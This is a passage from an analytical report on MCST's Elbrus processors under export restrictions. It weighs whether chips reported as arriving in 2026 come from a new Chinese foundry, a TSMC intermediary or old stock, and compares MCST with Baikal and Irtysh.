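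Some of the money may already be in place. Integral Systems' registered capital rose by 110.43 billion roubles to 154.6 billion, according to CNews' *Микроэлектронная мегакорпорация России обогатилась на 100 миллиардов* (2026). Experts expect the increase to pay for integrating existing companies, which would not by itself add capacity for advanced chips. Integration could also be slow and expensive. CNews' *«Ангстрем» могут забрать в мегакорпорацию в 2028 году* (2026) puts Angstrem's entry in 2028 to 2029 and its debt to the state development bank at 238.1 billion roubles, more than the draft provides for all of OMK in any single year.

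Three new plants are in the draft, according to CNews:

| Plant | Start | Planned completion | Possible use to MCST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips on 300 mm wafers, with a 14 nm process | Preparation in 2027–2029 | By 2036 | Successors to the 16 nm processors |
| Electronic modules, such as power supplies and displays | 2027 | Second half of 2028 | Little, since it would make no processors |
| Substrates for chip packages and modules | 2027 | 2031 | Package parts for processors made elsewhere |

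NM-Tech's 300 mm plant is a separate project with its own schedule. The 14 nm plant would be the most valuable of the three to MCST, but it might open 14 years after TSMC stopped deliveries. It would also need either imported lithography machines, which export controls block, or Russian ones far more advanced than the 130 nm model that Manturov promised.

MCST could still become an outside customer of OMK. According to CNews, OMK is to give Russian design companies access to its plants, and would itself order "second-level" chips, partly from foreign factories. These seem to be chips that Russian companies design but foreign plants may make, which would describe every current Elbrus processor. Even under the government's most ambitious plan, then, Russian-designed chips would still depend on foreign factories. Ordering through OMK would not remove the legal obstacle, because the US Russia-wide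 rule applies regardless of who places the order.

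## Have the restrictions held?

The restrictions seem to have stopped MCST's supply of new processors for about four years, but it is less certain that they still do. In June 2026 CNews reported that Elbrus chips were arriving again from a "friendly country", but nobody has shown publicly which factory made them, or when.

### The supply gap from 2022

The clearest official admission came from the digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, in December 2022. He told a meeting at the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, that companies had produced 23,000 computers, servers and storage systems with Russian-designed processors that year, according to Meduza. In *Russia's CPU Substitution Plan Hits a Snag*, Shilov splits the total into 15,000 PCs and 8,000 servers. Shadayev said there would have been many more if foreign manufacturers had shipped the Elbrus and Baikal processors they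 had already made. So some finished chips were stuck abroad and could have reached Russia later.

Manufacturers could have built the 23,000 machines from processors that reached Russia before the halt or shortly after it, so the machines are not evidence that supply continued. Baikal's last recorded shipment from TSMC was on 25 March 2022, about a month after the halt, according to Exovera's *Sanctioned Russian Chipmaker Baikal Electronics May be Resurrecting with Chinese Help*. The 23,000 figure also counts Elbrus and Baikal machines together, so it doesn't show how many contained MCST's chips.

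By 2024 MCST had little left to sell. According to www1.ru's *Russia Lacks Spare Servers with "Elbrus" Microprocessors* (2024), the company told the Interior Ministry, one of its main customers, that it had already distributed its existing Elbrus processors and that new ones were not yet in production. This is better evidence of a real gap in supply than the minister's statement, because MCST was explaining to a customer why it could not deliver.

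The size of the gap is hard to measure, because Exovera's trade data cover Baikal, not MCST.

### The report of June 2026

In a CNews report of 19 June 2026, four unnamed sources said that MCST had arranged production in a friendly country and was again bringing the Elbrus-2S3 and Elbrus-16S into Russia. Two of the sources worked at electronics makers and two were senior managers at chip companies. One of the four added that MCST had been working with electronics makers again since the spring and was ready to supply chips for them to adapt to their devices.

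*"Elbrus" is back in service*, www1.ru's summary of the CNews report, gives the quantities as thousands of the 16S and dozens of the 2S3. MCST did not comment.

Four sources from two parts of the industry are better evidence than one, but they may all have heard the story from MCST. The company had a reason to spread it, since a working supply chain would make MCST easier to sell. Elvis's management of MCST had ended by late 2025, ahead of a planned sale, www1.ru (2026) reports, and in January 2026 Andrei Pimenov, previously a marketing director at Elvis, replaced Alexander Kim as chief executive.

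Later articles add little independent support. Frontier India's *Mystery Surrounds Reported Return of Russian-Made Elbrus Chips* notes that the story depends on unnamed sources and has no official confirmation, and suggests that MCST is keeping quiet to protect its partner from sanctions. That is reasonable, but MCST would have just as much reason to keep quiet about a front company or a forgotten warehouse, so its silence doesn't favour any one explanation.

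Even if the report is accurate, the recovery is small. If "thousands" means about 3,000, the 16S chips would be enough for 1,500 two-processor servers. Manufacturers built 8,000 servers with Russian processors in 2022, a year the minister considered disappointing.

### New wafers, an intermediary or old stock?

The chips could have come from a new foundry, from TSMC through an intermediary, or from stock that TSMC made before the halt. Each source would leave different traces. A processor's package usually carries a date code giving the year and week of manufacture. The silicon inside has its own markings, and its layout is visible under a microscope once the package is removed.

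| Explanation | New physical design | Date code | Silicon | Trade records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another foundry | Needed for both chips | Probably 2025 or 2026 | A different layout from the TSMC chips | Repeated shipments from the new country, perhaps under other companies' names |
| TSMC through an intermediary | None | After the halt | The TSMC layout | Shipments from Taiwan to a third country, then to Russia |
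| Chips made before the halt | None | 2022 or earlier, unless a plant packaged them later | The TSMC layout | A few shipments from storage, then nothing |

Anyone with a 16S from before the halt and another from 2026 could therefore test the new-foundry explanation by comparing the silicon, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

A new foundry would almost certainly be Chinese. Exovera lists eight places with plants that can make chips at 16 nm or smaller, and all except China are close US allies or partners. The most likely company is SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation), a Shanghai foundry that has run a 14 nm process since 2019.

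MCST could not have used its TSMC layouts at either SMIC or Mikron, so it would have had to redo the physical design for SMIC's process. The circuits that connect the processor to memory and other devices are especially hard to move, because they are partly analogue and engineers tune them to one process. A redone design then needs new masks, samples and usually at least one round of corrections.

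MCST would have had to do this twice, because the 2S3 and the 16S are separate chips. It would also have had to move the 2S3's graphics circuits without support from Imagination, their British supplier.

Four years is long enough to redesign a large 16 nm processor, and according to Trushkin's slides, MCST still had a large development staff in 2025. Money was probably a bigger obstacle than time or staff. Such a redesign can easily cost tens of millions of dollars, and MCST spent part of this period under a competitor's management after failing to complete a defence order.

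A foundry of SMIC's size would have had little to gain from the order. If 16 nm circuits are 2 to 2.5 times as dense as those of the 28 nm Elbrus-8S, a 16S should measure roughly 550 to 700 square millimetres, and a 300 mm wafer would hold 75 to 100 of them. Even if half failed their tests, 3,000 good chips would need only 60 to 80 wafers. At ordinary prices, those wafers would probably bring in a few hundred thousand dollars.

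The risk would be much larger. Urusov recalls that in March 2022 the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, threatened to essentially shut SMIC down if it supplied Russia. He expected Chinese companies to comply after seeing what US sanctions had done to Huawei. He made that judgement in 2023, however, and SMIC was already under US restrictions. Exovera notes that SMIC quietly removed the 14 nm process from its website in March 2023, so an order at that node might attract less attention.

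The small number of 2S3 chips is also evidence against a new production run. The 2S3 has two cores, compared with sixteen in the 16S, and should be a smaller chip. A wafer should therefore hold at least a hundred of them, and foundries usually process wafers in batches of about 25. A few dozen chips could be samples from a test run or left over from an old order.

MCST could avoid the redesign by ordering from TSMC through a front company, which would submit MCST's existing layout as its own. Huawei may have used a similar route. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after a chip it had made for Sophgo turned up in a Huawei product. But TSMC had already made the 2S3 and the 16S, so it could compare any suspicious order with the original layouts. Since January 2025 it has also refused to ship chips of about 16 nm or below to Chinese customers unless they use a packaging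 company that the US government has approved, according to Exovera.

The use of an intermediary also fits poorly with the CNews report, since Russia classes Taiwan as unfriendly. The report's sources could have meant only that a friendly country packaged the chips, but an intermediary still seems the least likely explanation.

Using old stock would have required no engineering. Shadayev's statement shows that finished chips existed abroad, but not how many were Elbrus processors or which models. Whoever held them would have had to release them despite the restrictions, or sell them to someone who concealed their destination. Some of the stock may have been uncut wafers. If a plant in a friendly country packaged those in 2025 or 2026, the chips could carry new date codes, and people in the industry might honestly call the work production.

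Russia had some 2S3 chips during the gap, since Rostec (2024) announced that the sanctioned Bruk institute had built the MP21 board around one. According to Tom's Hardware's *Russian chipmaker unveils Raspberry Pi competitor*, Rostec said that it had many of the processors, had made a small pilot batch of boards and planned to produce thousands. This doesn't contradict what MCST told the Interior Ministry, because Rostec may have been holding chips that MCST had already distributed.

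Thousands of 16S chips are harder to explain as old stock. MCST had expected the processor to be ready for mass production only in late 2021, and a 16 nm wafer takes around three months to make, so TSMC would have had time for little more than the first production batches. But 60 to 80 wafers is about three batches, so the chips could still be old stock.

MCST's renewed work with electronics makers, however, suggests that the restrictions have not held. A company would hesitate to design a server around a processor that it could not reorder, so MCST was probably at least promising a continuing supply. But it may have promised more than it could deliver.

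Old stock therefore seems the best explanation for the 2S3. For the 16S, the evidence is too limited to choose between old stock and new Chinese wafers.

### Baikal and Irtysh

Baikal's experience shows how hard it is to tell old stock from new production. In autumn 2024 the deputy trade minister, Vasily Shpak, announced that about 1,000 Baikal-S server processors had reached Russia. The deliveries included products that had been stuck abroad, according to TrendForce's *Russia Reportedly Resumes Baikal-S Processor Production Despite Sanctions* (2024). An industry source told CNews that most of the chips already had buyers and that several companies were waiting for more. Baikal would not say how it had solved the supply problem.

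The TrendForce headline refers to resumed production, but Shpak reportedly spoke of resumed supply. The story about Elbrus could easily contain the same confusion.

Exovera nonetheless thinks that Baikal had probably found a new manufacturer, most likely a Chinese one. It argues that a leftover batch was unlikely to surface so long after the halt, and that reports of another batch due at the end of 2025 suggest a new production run. It also cites a May 2025 job advertisement in which Baikal sought someone who had experience organising chip production, including outside Russia, and understood export controls. The advertisement is good evidence that Baikal wanted a foreign manufacturer, but it doesn't show that the company had one. Exovera does not discuss Shpak's remark about chips held up abroad.

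Urusov provides some indirect support for Exovera. He wrote in 2023 that mass production of Baikal's 16 nm server chip had never begun, which leaves it unclear where 1,000 old ones would have come from. They could have come from an early production batch, since 1,000 chips of that size would need only about 20 wafers.

Official paperwork may not show where a chip was made either. In January 2025 Baikal obtained a declaration of conformity, a routine document for products sold in Russia, which gave the chip's place of origin as Russia, although no Russian plant could have made it. A similar document for an Elbrus processor would be no better evidence of which foundry made it.

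Tramplin Electronics, which developed the Irtysh processor, registered as a company on 4 April 2025 and within a year was announcing samples with 16 and 32 cores. dev.ua's *The Russian company, which is less than a year old* finds their specifications identical to those of the LS3C6000 series from the Chinese designer Loongson, including the clock speeds, memory channels and calculated performance. The chips date from the third week of 2026, and dev.ua concludes that they are almost certainly Loongson processors with Cyrillic labels. In July 2026 Tramplin also received permission to sell Loongson servers in Russia and its customs union, despite complaints from the industry ministry, according to CNews' *Разработчик процессора «Иртыш» получил разрешение на продажу китайских серверов Loongson в России* (2026).

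MCST could not easily do the same. Software compiled for Elbrus would not run on a Loongson chip, and no other company is known to design processors with the Elbrus instruction set. Any chip that runs Elbrus software at normal speed is therefore very likely to be MCST's own design, whoever manufactured it.

Irtysh makes Chinese help for MCST somewhat more plausible, because it suggests that recently made Chinese server processors can reach Russian companies. But selling a Chinese chip to a Russian distributor is much simpler than manufacturing a sanctioned Russian company's design.

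### Elbrus hardware since the report

Less than three weeks after the CNews report, the Russian technology company Sitronics Group announced prototypes of a server with two Elbrus-16S processors. The server is intended for secure parts of critical infrastructure, according to CNews' *Sitronics Group разработала опытные образцы высокопроизводительного сервера на базе российского процессора «Эльбрус-16С»* (2026). MCST tested it in its own laboratories, and Konstantin Trushkin praised its room for expansion, according to Frontier India's *Russia Unveils Powerful New Elbrus-16S Server*. In September the server passed stability tests with Alt Server, a Russian operating system, according to CNews' *Разработанный Sitronics Group сервер на процессоре «Эльбрус-16С» успешно прошел тестирование* (2026).

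The server shows that Sitronics had working 16S chips and thought the processor was worth investing in. It doesn't show when or where the chips were made. A handful of prototypes needs perhaps a few dozen processors, and engineering samples from 2021 or 2022 would be enough.

The timing slightly weakens the idea that Sitronics was using newly delivered chips. Designing a two-processor motherboard often takes about a year, but MCST reportedly went back to electronics makers only in spring 2026. Sitronics probably began the work earlier, either with older chips or because it knew that more were coming. A production order for hundreds of servers, with deliveries that a customer confirms, would be better evidence of renewed supply.

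Vedomosti reported in September 2026 that the Soyuz-5 rocket has an eight-core Elbrus processor, apparently for the ground control system, but this is even weaker evidence. The processor must be an 8S or an 8SV, and the CNews report doesn't mention either among the resumed deliveries. Space projects choose and test their electronics years before launch and need very few processors, so the chips could easily have been in Russia since before the invasion.

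### How much of MCST's decline did the restrictions cause?

The restrictions caused most of the break in supply. TSMC was the only manufacturer of MCST's current processors, and MCST lost it within days of the US rule that covers chips made abroad for Russia. Baikal had a different architecture and different customers for some of its products, but it lost TSMC at the same time and had the same shortage. A failure inside MCST is unlikely to explain both companies' shortages. There had been complaints about Elbrus supply before the invasion, so some shortages might have continued without the restrictions, but not a four-year halt.

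The restrictions are probably also part of the reason MCST hasn't released a new processor since 2022. Engineers can work on the architecture without a foundry, but they need to know which foundry's design rules to follow before they can finish a layout.

It is less clear that the restrictions caused the missed defence order. www1.ru attributed the 2024 change of management to a lack of new processor batches, which would make the change a result of losing TSMC. But www1.ru (2024) said at the time that the failure could have been in research and development.

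Demand was a separate problem. Potential customers in banking had called Elbrus processors "completely unacceptable", according to Tom's Hardware. Intel processors run about 97% of the equipment in Russian government agencies and AMD processors another 2%, according to www1.ru, which leaves roughly 1% for Elbrus, Baikal and all others. Because equipment stays in use for years, these shares must partly reflect what agencies bought before 2022, while TSMC was still supplying MCST.

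The shortage then made it harder for the state to increase demand. Stanislav Poplavsky, strategy director of the electronics maker Fplus, told www1.ru that the regulator could not encourage purchases of Russian electronics while nobody knew how many processors would be available. Without the restrictions, MCST would probably have sold many more chips after 2022, but mainly to state customers who had political or security reasons to choose them over Intel's.
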